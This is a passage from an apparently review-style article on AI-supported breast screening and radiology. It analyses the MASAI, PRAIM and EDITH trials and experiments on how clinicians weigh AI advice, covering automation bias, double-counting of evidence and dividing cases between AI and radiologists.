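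The published rates correspond to 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The ratio of the rates is 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the effect of AI-supported screening might be anywhere from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 18%. The trial met its target because 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20, but it did not establish a reduction. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41).

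Press reports often presented the 0.88 as a finding. Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that AI-supported mammography reduces interval cancers by 12%. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a 2026 position paper from an expert panel, repeats the figure but adds that it was not significant. Gommers was more careful in AJMC, an American managed-care journal, saying that the results "potentially justify" using AI to ease radiologists' workload.

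The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer (p = 0.031) but easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, screen-detected and interval combined, that were found at screening, which was 338 of 420 with AI and 262 of 355 without. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group has 65 more. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers.

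Chance may explain some of the 65. Others are probably cancers that women in the control group also had, and that their next screen would find. The rest may be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms. Detecting these cancers exposes women to unnecessary treatment, yet under this formula each one raises the sensitivity.

Hernström and colleagues answer the worry about overdiagnosis by looking at the types of cancer found. Of the 76 extra cancers in the AI group, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond the duct or lobule where they began. The AI group had no more low-grade ductal cancers in situ, the type most likely to be harmless, than the control group. It had 12 more high-grade ones, which often become invasive, and 46 more invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, the stage when treatment is most likely to work.

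This answer is reasonable but incomplete. Among the invasive cancers, the largest increase was in grade I, usually the slowest-growing (100 with AI, 67 without), and the authors accept that the nine extra in situ cancers of intermediate grade could add to overdiagnosis. The follow-up is mildly encouraging. Gommers and colleagues counted 38 interval cancers larger than 20 mm with AI and 48 without, and 43 interval cancers of the subtypes with a poorer outlook with AI and 59 without. They present these counts descriptively, without testing the differences.

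### How radiologists used the scores

The trial's designers wanted the score to influence the radiologists, an effect that Hernström and colleagues call a "beneficial bias". Radiologists should be slower to recall a patient if they know that cancer is very rare among low-scoring images, and slower to dismiss a faint sign if they know that it is common among high-scoring ones. This is good judgment if the score justifies the weight that radiologists give it, and automation bias if it doesn't.

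The AI gave 655 examinations its extra-high label, and the radiologists were told to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled 38.9%, or about 255, and dismissed about 400. Either many of the AI's most confident flags were obvious false alarms, or the radiologists also dismissed some that were not.

These overrides reduced false alarms. If the radiologists had recalled all 655 women, and none of the 400 had cancer, the share of recalled women who had cancer would have dropped from 30.5% to about 22%, below the control group's 25.5%. Hernström and colleagues cite the low recall rate as evidence that radiologists should make the final decision.

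In an earlier report on the first 80,000 women, radiologists recalled 189 women from the extra-high group, of whom 136 (72%) had cancer, according to Springer Medicine. The extra-high group made up 1.2% of examinations but contained more than half of all the cancers found in the AI arm. By calculation, the radiologists dismissed about 300 other extra-high examinations at that stage.

Some of the women they dismissed may have had cancer, but the 2025 paper cannot show how many because it counted only cancers found at screening. Evidence from Norway suggests there were probably some. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* applied the AI to past examinations and found that 45% of those that preceded an interval cancer scored 10 with the version used in MASAI. However, a score of 10 covers far more examinations than the extra-high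 label does.

The radiologists found very few cancers in examinations with low scores. In the first 80,000 women, they read about 5,000 examinations scored 1 to 7 for every cancer they detected, compared with 212 for scores of 8 and 9. Eleven of the trial's 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year. A radiologist with that workload who read only examinations scored 1 to 7 might find one cancer a year, and no second radiologist would read the images after them.

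The trial did not directly test whether seeing the score changed the radiologists' threshold for recall. They always had access to the score, so nobody recorded what the same radiologist would have decided without it. Laboratory experiments in which radiologists see deliberately wrong AI ratings are better suited to that question. The overall recall rate was 8% higher with AI, but this could be due to chance.

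Their behaviour may have changed over time. Among the first 80,000 women, detection was about 20% higher with AI (6.1 cancers per 1,000 against 5.1). *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that this increase was not statistically significant. By the end of the trial, the increase was 29%. Subtracting the early results from the final ones leaves roughly 94 cancers with AI and 58 without among the last 26,000 women, an increase of about 60%.

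Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to work with the AI, and perhaps trusting it more as they saw its flags confirmed. That is plausible, but the control group's detection rate also fell in the later period, from 5.1 to about 4.5 per 1,000, which learning to use AI would not explain. The difference between the early and late results is small enough to be due to chance.

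### PRAIM: a warning after the radiologist's verdict

In MASAI, radiologists could see the AI's score from the start. In the German study PRAIM, the software did not label the most suspicious examinations, and it showed an alert only if the radiologist had cleared one of them. The study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, used software from the Berlin company Vara, whose staff co-wrote the paper with others.

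In the AI group, the software tagged the least suspicious 59% of examinations as "normal" in the worklist. If a radiologist judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a warning called the "safety net" appeared, with the suspicious area marked on the images. The radiologist then had to either accept the warning and change the verdict or reject the warning. The remaining examinations had neither a tag nor a warning.

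| What happened in the AI group (260,739 women) | Examinations |
|---|---|
| The AI judged the images highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| The radiologist had cleared them, so the warning appeared | 2,233 |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 |
| The radiologist rejected the warning | 1,156 |
| The woman was recalled after an accepted warning | 541 |
| She had cancer | 204 |

This sequence records a clinician's first decision, the AI's disagreement and the clinician's final decision during routine screening, which none of the eye-care studies did. Radiologists in PRAIM accepted 48% of the warnings and found cancer after about one warning in 11. The ear specialists and trainees in Seoul switched to the AI's diagnosis in 79% of disagreements, but the AI in that study was nearly always right.

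The consensus conference then removed about half of the accepted warnings before anyone contacted the women. Of the 541 women recalled, 38% had cancer, a far higher share than among recalled women in general. A reader who accepts a doubtful warning therefore does little harm if colleagues review the case before recall.

Two radiologists read every examination, and for more than half of the women in the AI group, only one of them was using the AI. The other might have spotted some of the 204 cancers anyway, so Eisemann and colleagues may be overstating slightly when they say that these cancers would have been missed without the warnings.

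The 1,156 rejected warnings are harder to judge. Each rejection may have spared a healthy woman a recall or left a cancer undetected, and the paper does not report which, leaving that to two or three years of follow-up. Each rejection also creates a record that the software marked an area as suspicious and a named clinician disagreed, which could matter in a lawsuit over a missed cancer.

The "normal" tag may have influenced radiologists too. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it could reduce unnecessary recalls through automation bias. The raw counts are a poor test of this, because radiologists in the control group could also have seen the tag in the worklist before they opened the images in other software. Among women whose images were tagged normal, radiologists recalled more in the AI group (12.3 per 1,000) than in the control group (10.8 per 1,000). They also found fewer cancers among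 these women in the AI group, 20 in 154,891 compared with 25 in 107,164. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36.

Perhaps some radiologists were less watchful in the AI viewer, which could show the images tagged as normal one after another to speed up reading. But the numbers are small, and the radiologists and women in the two groups differed in other ways, so this needs testing in a randomised trial.

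The paper also calculates what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. The radiologists would have had 57% fewer images to read and recalled 15% fewer women than the control group, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher. But screening would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations by recalling 1,905 women.

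### Who ended up in PRAIM's AI group

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI-supported viewer for each examination, and an examination counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. They could see the "normal" tag in the worklist before they chose, which was a problem because some radiologists read the normal-tagged images in the AI viewer, then switched to their old software for the rest.

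They did this because the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images together, which helps with difficult cases, and because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other at consensus conferences. But this habit put too many easy, healthy cases in the AI group and too many cancers in the control group, so a simple comparison would have understated what the AI contributed to detection.

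When the team learned of the problem, it changed its analysis. For each examination, it estimated how likely its pair of radiologists was to use the AI viewer for an image with that tag. It gave the most weight to examinations where the pair was about as likely to use the viewer as not, and little weight to those from pairs who almost always or almost never used it.

| | AI group, raw | Control group, raw | AI group, corrected | Control group, corrected |
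|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

The correction more than doubles the gain in cancers detected and changes the AI group's recalls from 16% above the control group's to 2.5% below. The habit of reading easy cases with the AI cannot explain the excess in the raw figures, because it would have lowered the AI group's recalls. More likely, pairs of radiologists who recalled many women also used the AI more often.

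The correction is sensible, and the result held up when the PRAIM team varied its methods. The team also ran a check in which the AI should have had no effect, and found a difference of 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check could have missed a fairly large remaining bias. PRAIM and MASAI both claim that AI finds more cancers without more recalls, but PRAIM relied on a statistical model where MASAI used random assignment.

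PRAIM also raises more concern about overdiagnosis than MASAI. After correction, radiologists using AI found one more cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 per 1,000 of that increase was ductal carcinoma in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues reply that some of the in situ cancers would have become invasive and appeared later, but accept that only follow-up can show how many.

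### Would the Swedish result hold elsewhere?

Hernström and colleagues acknowledge that their trial took place in one country, with one make of mammography machine and one AI product. Swedish radiologists also recall very few women, 1.9% in the control group compared with 3.8% in PRAIM's control group. Radiologists who recall more readily might dismiss fewer of the AI's false flags, and so could raise false alarms that MASAI avoided. On diversity, Hernström and colleagues point out that up to 35% of the people in the area have an immigrant background, though the trial did not record ethnicity.

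AI also increased cancer detection in other screening programmes, but by less than in MASAI. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, compares MASAI with two other prospective studies. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased detection by 4%. In South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram, AI support increased detection by 13.8% in the AI-STREAM study. The review calculates an average for the three studies but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. Hernström and colleagues think MASAI's larger increase may come from its software, or from letting radiologists see the AI's scores and marks while they read.

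The objection that MASAI tested only one product also applies to the version, since the trial used only Transpara 1.7. In the Norwegian comparison, version 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave that score to 93.5%. With the newer version, two radiologists would therefore read the images of more women with cancer. That seems like an improvement, but the trial did not test it, so a hospital that buys the system now is relying on results from an older version.

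The readers' experience may matter more than either. All but two of MASAI's 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience, and the low number of false alarms depended on their confidence in dismissing 61% of the AI's strongest flags. In the Seoul ear study, junior doctors followed the AI more often than professors did. Hernström and colleagues do not list experience among the trial's limitations. PRAIM partly addresses this by including all 119 radiologists at its sites, whatever their experience, but it does not report results for the less experienced ones.

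MASAI's radiologists also knew which group they were reading for, since they rolled a die before each session to choose the group. They may have been more attentive in the AI sessions. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, was one of the readers and the only reader who knew the early results while the trial was running.

### EDITH: AI as a second reader in Britain

A British trial called EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should answer several of these objections. It is due to include nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites. According to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*, researchers have approved four AI systems for it. Each site will use one, chosen at random.

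The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three groups. All women screened at the same clinic on the same day will be in the same group.

| Group | What the AI does | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | Nothing | Two |
| AI as second reader | Checks the images after a human expert | One, with arbitration if the AI disagrees |
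| AI triage | Rates the images first, and readers can see the rating | One if the likelihood of cancer is low, two if it is high |

The triage group resembles MASAI, except that images with a very high AI score will always go to arbitration, where a third expert or a panel makes the final decision. In MASAI, the ordinary readers could dismiss such a score themselves.

Sian Taylor-Phillips, one of the trial's two leaders, says that NHS staff will still make all clinical decisions. According to the trial's registration, at least two human experts will make the final decisions about cancer detection. This cannot be true for every woman, because no second person will look at an image if one expert clears it and the AI either agrees or has rated it as low risk. In those cases a clinician makes the decision, but the AI's output determines that one clinician's judgment is enough.

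The target in EDITH is at least one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, with no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. In MASAI, there were 1.4 extra cancers detected and 1.5 extra recalls per 1,000. The EDITH researchers will also record how readers behave, including how their experience, their time on the task and the AI's threshold affect their performance. The trial is large enough to compare outcomes by ethnicity, which was not possible in MASAI.

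EDITH started late. The government announced it in February 2025, with plans to begin that April using five AI systems, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*. The registration later gave 1 May 2026 as the date for the first participant. Recruitment began in Cambridge on 23 November 2026, NDTV's *Can AI Detect Breast Cancer Earlier?* reports, and the other sites are due to follow over the coming months.

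British radiologists are short of both staff and time. Stephen Harden, president of the Royal College of Radiologists, told LBC that more than a fifth of breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030 and that the trial will not be a quick fix (*NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*). The first analysis will cover only recalls and cancers found at screening. Britain screens women every three years, so even if enrolment ends in November 2028 as planned, the count of interval cancers cannot be complete before late 2031.

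## Radiology experiments: following wrong advice and discounting right advice

In laboratory experiments, researchers decide who sees the AI's output and can pick cases in which it is wrong. This lets them measure how often the output changes radiologists' decisions, which MASAI could not do. The results seem to conflict, because radiologists in some experiments accepted AI ratings they should have rejected, while those in the largest gave too little weight to AI predictions that were more accurate than most of their own.

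### Wrong ratings on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard reporting scale for breast images, which runs from normal to very likely cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed these ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them.

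The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years in practice, according to Inside Precision Medicine. Experience greatly improved accuracy when the suggestion was wrong but made almost no difference when it was right. Even so, the very experienced radiologists rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly after a wrong suggestion. These percentages imply that, across the 40 test mammograms, the very experienced group was right about 71% of the time and the inexperienced group about 62%, compared with 70% for someone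 who copied every suggestion.

Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in screening would mean unnecessary recalls. A smaller experiment on brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found the same pattern. The AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the AI, but only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The experiment had only nine readers, so one or two unusual people could have affected the result.

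The figures from the mammogram experiment do not transfer directly to a clinic. The 27 radiologists were split into three groups, so each group was small. The error rate was also unnatural. After ten correct answers, the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. It is hard to say which way this distorts the result, because frequent errors might have made the radiologists suspicious, while in practice they might not expect a rare error. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that the experiment measured responses to what radiologists thought was an AI, not to a product in use.

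None of the radiologists rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so it is unknown how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. A wrong rating also does not always lead to a wrong decision. For example, a woman with a normal mammogram and one with a harmless finding would both go home without further tests, although their BI-RADS ratings differ.

### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

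A newer British experiment addressed two of these weaknesses by using a real AI and recording what readers decided without it. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, assess 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, the readers assessed the same mammograms with software from the company Lunit that marked suspicious areas and scored each one.

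The team chose cases that the AI often got wrong. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 healthy women.

| Cases on which the AI was wrong | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed: share that readers recalled | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI marked: share that readers cleared | 21% | 39% |

The drop in the first row amounts to four or five more missed cancers out of 14 for a typical reader. Surprisingly, the second row shows that readers recalled fewer healthy women when they saw wrong marks from the AI. In one normal case described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a false alarm without the AI, but only two did so with it, although it had marked three areas. Those marks had scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, and readers may have found these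 low scores reassuring.

In both rows, readers recalled fewer women with the AI. The round with the AI always came second, and readers may have become more reluctant to recall anyone by then. If so, automation bias explains only part of the lost sensitivity.

The eye-tracking data does little to explain the 32-point fall in sensitivity. When readers viewed cancers that the AI had missed, their eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. Their pauses were also slightly shorter on some images, at 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. The researchers' conference abstract links the shorter pauses to false alarms, whereas AuntMinnie links them to missed cancers. AuntMinnieEurope's opinion article *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* attributes the missed cancers to these changes. But a 6% change in how often the eyes settle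 seems too small to account for such a large fall, so some readers probably looked at the tumour and dismissed it.

Narrower attention can also help. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI support looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately. *AI system found to boost mammo lesion detection without increasing reading time* (Iversen, 2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 cases, half of them with cancer. Their scores separated cancers from healthy cases better with AI, but *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025) reports no difference in sensitivity, specificity or reading time, so it is not clear that their recall decisions improved.

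MASAI's higher detection rate is compatible with readers finding far fewer of the cancers that an AI misses, because an accurate AI misses few. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, an AI with 90% sensitivity would miss six. At the rates in the British experiment, readers would find about four of those six alone and about two with the AI. Readers would still find more cancers overall if the AI's marks helped them find at least three more of the other 54.

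### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts, who examine tissue samples for disease. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumour cells. The percentage matters because the team's benchmark DNA test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells to give a reliable result.

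The experts assessed 20 images unaided and, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Although the estimates became more accurate on average, switching to the AI's side of the 25% threshold introduced slightly more errors than it corrected. Experts switched in 67 of the 560 aided estimates. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

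Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 estimates. The 560 include estimates for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the rate at which experts gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong must have been higher. The 7% is therefore not comparable with the much larger effects in the mammogram experiments.

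The team also measured anchoring, the tendency of people's final judgments to stay close to a number they have seen. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. An expert who estimated 20% alone and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would typically finish near 30%, which is above the threshold.

Averaging two independent, equally good estimates is sensible, so moving halfway is not necessarily a bias. Worryingly, the experts still moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, although they moved less.

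With a ten-second countdown, participants gave the AI more weight (0.48, up from 0.41). There were 19 harmful switches both with and without the countdown, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with it and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that the timer only roughly imitates a busy workday. Still, radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of only 16 seconds on images the AI had tagged as normal.

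### Chest X-rays: accurate advice, no better decisions

The experiments so far focus on what happens when the AI is wrong. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues tested whether AI advice helps overall, with 227 radiologists. They studied diagnosis, not screening. The X-rays came from patients with possible chest disease, and radiologists normally read such images when a treating doctor requests it.

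The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's history, or with both. For each possible finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The AI was CheXpert, an academic system published in 2019, which also estimated probabilities but used only the X-ray. The reference standard was the average view of five chest specialists, so "accuracy" means agreement with those specialists.

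The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities in and around the heart. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings. A person who perfectly combined the AI's assessment with a typical radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

The radiologists did not achieve this gain. When they could see the AI's probabilities, their own moved 18% closer, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. The patient's history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

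Radiologists' average performance stayed flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but hurt those who had been confident that the finding was absent.

### How far a prediction should change a radiologist's mind

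Extra information should not make people do worse, on average, if they use it correctly. Correct use means Bayesian updating, the rule for how much new evidence should change a probability.

Suppose a radiologist reads X-rays from 200 patients and gives each patient a 50% chance of having a lung opacity, a cloudy area that may be fluid or infection. If the radiologist's probabilities are accurate, 100 of these patients have an opacity and 100 do not. Now suppose the AI gives a probability of 30% to 10 of the patients who have an opacity and 20 of those who do not. Of the 30 patients with that prediction, 10 have an opacity, so the radiologist should lower the probability for each of them from 50% to 33%.

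The radiologists in the experiment departed from this rule in two ways. First, they treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen. If only 10% of all patients have an opacity, a prediction of 30% looks like evidence that this patient has one. It raises the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Applying that factor to the radiologist's own even odds gives 3.9:1, a probability of 79%.

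This counts the same evidence twice, because the radiologist's 50% estimate already takes into account the cloudy area the AI is responding to. The new information is that the AI's prediction is lower than it usually is for patients who look like this and do have an opacity.

The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight. In the model that best fits their answers, the AI's evidence has a weight of 0.26 and the radiologist's own view a weight of 0.88, where 1 would be correct for both:

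odds after seeing the AI = (factor from the AI)^0.26 × (radiologist's own odds)^0.88

With a factor of 3.9 and even odds, this gives about 1.4 to 1, or 59%. The radiologist in the example therefore moves from 50% up to 59% instead of down to 33%. The low weight limits the damage, since full weight would have produced 79%. (The patient numbers are invented for illustration, but the two weights are the estimates in the paper.)

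Too little weight alone cannot explain why the AI made some decisions worse. A radiologist who made only that mistake would move in the right direction but stop too soon, and would still gain something. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted the readings by what a person who double-counts evidence would do:

| Effect of double-counting | Share of readings | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
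| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The error is on a 100-point scale, and the changes almost exactly cancel out. This fits the double-counting explanation better than the alternatives the team tested. For instance, radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, whereas fear of being sued might have made them willing to raise a probability but not to lower it.

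The weights are averages across radiologists who differed widely, and 48% of them improved with the AI. The analysis also assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture what they saw in the X-ray, apart from details unrelated to the AI's prediction. If they do not, the estimate of how much the radiologist's information overlaps with the AI's prediction will be wrong.

### How both results can hold

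A radiologist can give the AI too little weight in general and still make errors by following it. Dratsch and colleagues' most striking figures come only from cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong, so any weight given to it was too much. Agarwal and colleagues averaged over many cases in which the AI was right and more weight would have helped. Reducing radiologists' trust in the AI would improve their decisions when it is wrong but worsen them when it is right.

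The form of the advice also differed. A radiologist can adopt a suggested BI-RADS category as it is, especially when two neighbouring categories are hard to tell apart. A probability has to be combined with the radiologist's own view, and a small shift in the resulting estimate may not change the decision. For example, a radiologist who follows up anything above 50% would change the decision if their estimate moved from 45% to 55%, but not if it moved from 10% to 20%.

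The experiments also use different measures. The mammogram radiologists never gave a rating without a suggestion, so nobody can calculate how much weight they placed on the suggestions. Some may have agreed with a wrong suggestion because they would have made the same mistake alone.

### Why experience is a poor guide to who benefits

If hospitals could identify the radiologists whom AI helps, they could give it only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for a way to identify these radiologists, using data on 140 radiologists and 15 possible findings from the chest X-ray experiment.

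Radiologists differed in how much AI helped them. Average error fell by 0.47 points on a 100-point scale in the half who benefited more, and rose by 0.36 in the other half. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit more. The group that these characteristics predicted would benefit more improved by 0.07 points, and the other group by 0.09.

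Weaker radiologists did not reliably benefit more, either. They appear to in a simple analysis, because a radiologist who happens to misjudge a patient when working alone will probably do better on the same patient the next time, with or without AI. Yu and colleagues corrected for this by measuring skill on one set of patients and benefit on another, and the relationship between the two was then no longer statistically significant. The AI's accuracy mattered more, with radiologists gaining more when its prediction was closer to the truth.

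This is compatible with the finding that experience protects against wrong ratings. Experienced clinicians may reject more advice of both kinds, so the errors they avoid by rejecting wrong advice may be offset by the errors they make by rejecting right advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that experts with more years of practice relied less on the AI overall, and noted that these experts may also underuse accurate advice. The groups also differ, as Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at a median of six years' experience, far below the average in the most experienced mammogram group.

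A hospital therefore has to test its own staff on many cases. How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may help predict who benefits. In a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, those who judged it better gained more from the AI.

### Reading first, uncertainty and explanations

One safeguard is to have the clinician record a decision before seeing the AI's output. This guarantees that someone has searched the whole image and leaves a record of an independent judgment, which may also matter to jurors, but it does not stop people from abandoning right answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* describes an experiment in which participants interpreted X-rays before they saw an AI's heatmap and verdict. Correct AI feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points,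 or by 9.6 points among students.

In one version of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists likewise assessed every patient alone before they saw the AI. Across all three versions, radiologists still showed no significant average gain. Agarwal and colleagues used this order to compare each radiologist's answers, not to test it as a remedy, so it may still help a little.

Clinicians may also change an answer without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainees reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. Some changed their rating because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was trust in the AI.

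In screening, reading the image before seeing the AI's marks would help most with the few cancers that the AI leaves unmarked, because the reader would have searched the image before the absence of a mark could reassure them. But someone must then fully read thousands of normal images, which removes much of the time saved. Most flags shown after a reader has judged an image clear are also false alarms. Even in PRAIM, only about one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. Gommers told AuntMinnie, in *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, that her team is comparing AI support shown immediately with support shown only on request.

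Another common proposal is to show the AI's uncertainty. In a press release from RSNA, the North American radiology society, Dratsch suggested displaying the probability of each output. The chest X-ray experiment did this, and radiologists did worse when the displayed probability was in the middle of the range. They saw that the AI was unsure but drew the wrong conclusion. Low scores may have helped the British mammogram readers dismiss false marks, but no group saw the marks without the scores, so this is a guess.

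Low prevalence makes probabilities even harder to use. In breast screening, where a woman's starting chance of cancer is typically 0.6%, evidence strong enough to raise a probability from 50% to 90% would raise hers to only about 5%. A clinician may find 5% reassuring even though it is nearly nine times the usual risk. And if the developers trained the AI on a data set in which half the women had cancer, it may display far higher probabilities than a screening population justifies.

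There is even less evidence that explanations help. The experts in Rosbach and colleagues' study saw similar example images and the cells that the AI had identified, but they made more harmful switches than helpful ones. Everyone saw these explanations, so the study cannot show whether they helped or hurt. The glaucoma referral experiment compared versions with and without explanations, and the explanations did not clearly help optometrists tell right advice from wrong.

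An explanation is also little help when the AI misses a cancer, because there is no mark to explain. In screening, most explanations would accompany false alarms, and readers would need time to consider each one. The British readers took a median of 25 seconds on cases without marks and 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

### Training and incentives

The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had more preparation than many clinicians get. They received figures on the AI's accuracy, saw its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools before. Only 16% considered the AI inaccurate, yet as a group they gave it too little weight and double-counted its evidence.

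This is evidence only against short introductions. The preparation did not specifically teach radiologists to account for the overlap between their own view and the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists combined the two correctly, AI-assisted radiologists would be the best choice for many more patients, so better training could be very valuable. Warnings alone seem to have little effect. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians in another chest X-ray experiment followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

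Dratsch also proposed making users feel accountable for their decisions. In the closest test of this, Agarwal and colleagues offered some of the radiologists a $120 bonus, which they were more likely to receive if their answers were more accurate. The offer made no significant difference, but a small bonus is not the same as having to answer to an injured patient.

Screening gives clinicians few chances to learn from experience. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see about 30 women with cancer, and an AI with a sensitivity of 90% would miss three of them. If the radiologist misses them too, the cancers may not be found for a year or more, and the radiologist may not hear about them. A course can provide more practice by using cases with many AI errors, but radiologists may then learn to expect errors far more often than they occur.

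### Dividing the cases between AI and radiologist

Agarwal and colleagues favour a different solution, in which the AI decides some cases alone and radiologists decide most of the others without seeing its prediction. When the AI was confident that a finding was absent, it was more accurate alone than a radiologist who could see its prediction. When it was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, and seeing its prediction made them less accurate.

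The best division of cases between radiologists and the AI depends on the cost of missing a finding. The team assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and used the radiologists' own decisions to estimate that a false alarm is half as bad as a miss. For lung opacities, the AI should decide nearly every case if a miss costs less than about $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take on up to 51% of cases and work without the AI in most of them. At the division with the fewest costly errors, decisions would be better than those of radiologists alone, and reading would cost $4.90 less per patient.

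The argument for dividing cases this way is persuasive for the radiologists and software in this experiment, but nobody has tested the division on patients. It was calculated from earlier readings, and radiologists may read differently once they know that the AI has removed the easy cases. The calculation also covers only one finding at a time. If an AI is confident that a patient's lungs are clear but unsure about the heart, a radiologist still has to read the X-ray. A more accurate AI than CheXpert would probably take a larger share of the cases. If radiologists learned to use the AI's predictions properly, assistance would be worthwhile again.

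Breast screening looks well suited to such a division because most images are normal. In MASAI, radiologists read roughly 5,000 low-scoring examinations for every cancer they found among them. At $10 a reading, the price used for chest X-rays, those readings would cost about $50,000 per cancer. Whether this is too much depends on how many of these cancers would have harmed the woman and how many others the AI would have missed working alone.

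The same rarity makes it hard to count the cancers an AI misses. A programme that let the AI alone clear women with low scores would need to follow tens of thousands of them for years to learn how many cancers the AI had missed.

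## Colonoscopy: whether clinicians detect less once the AI is switched off

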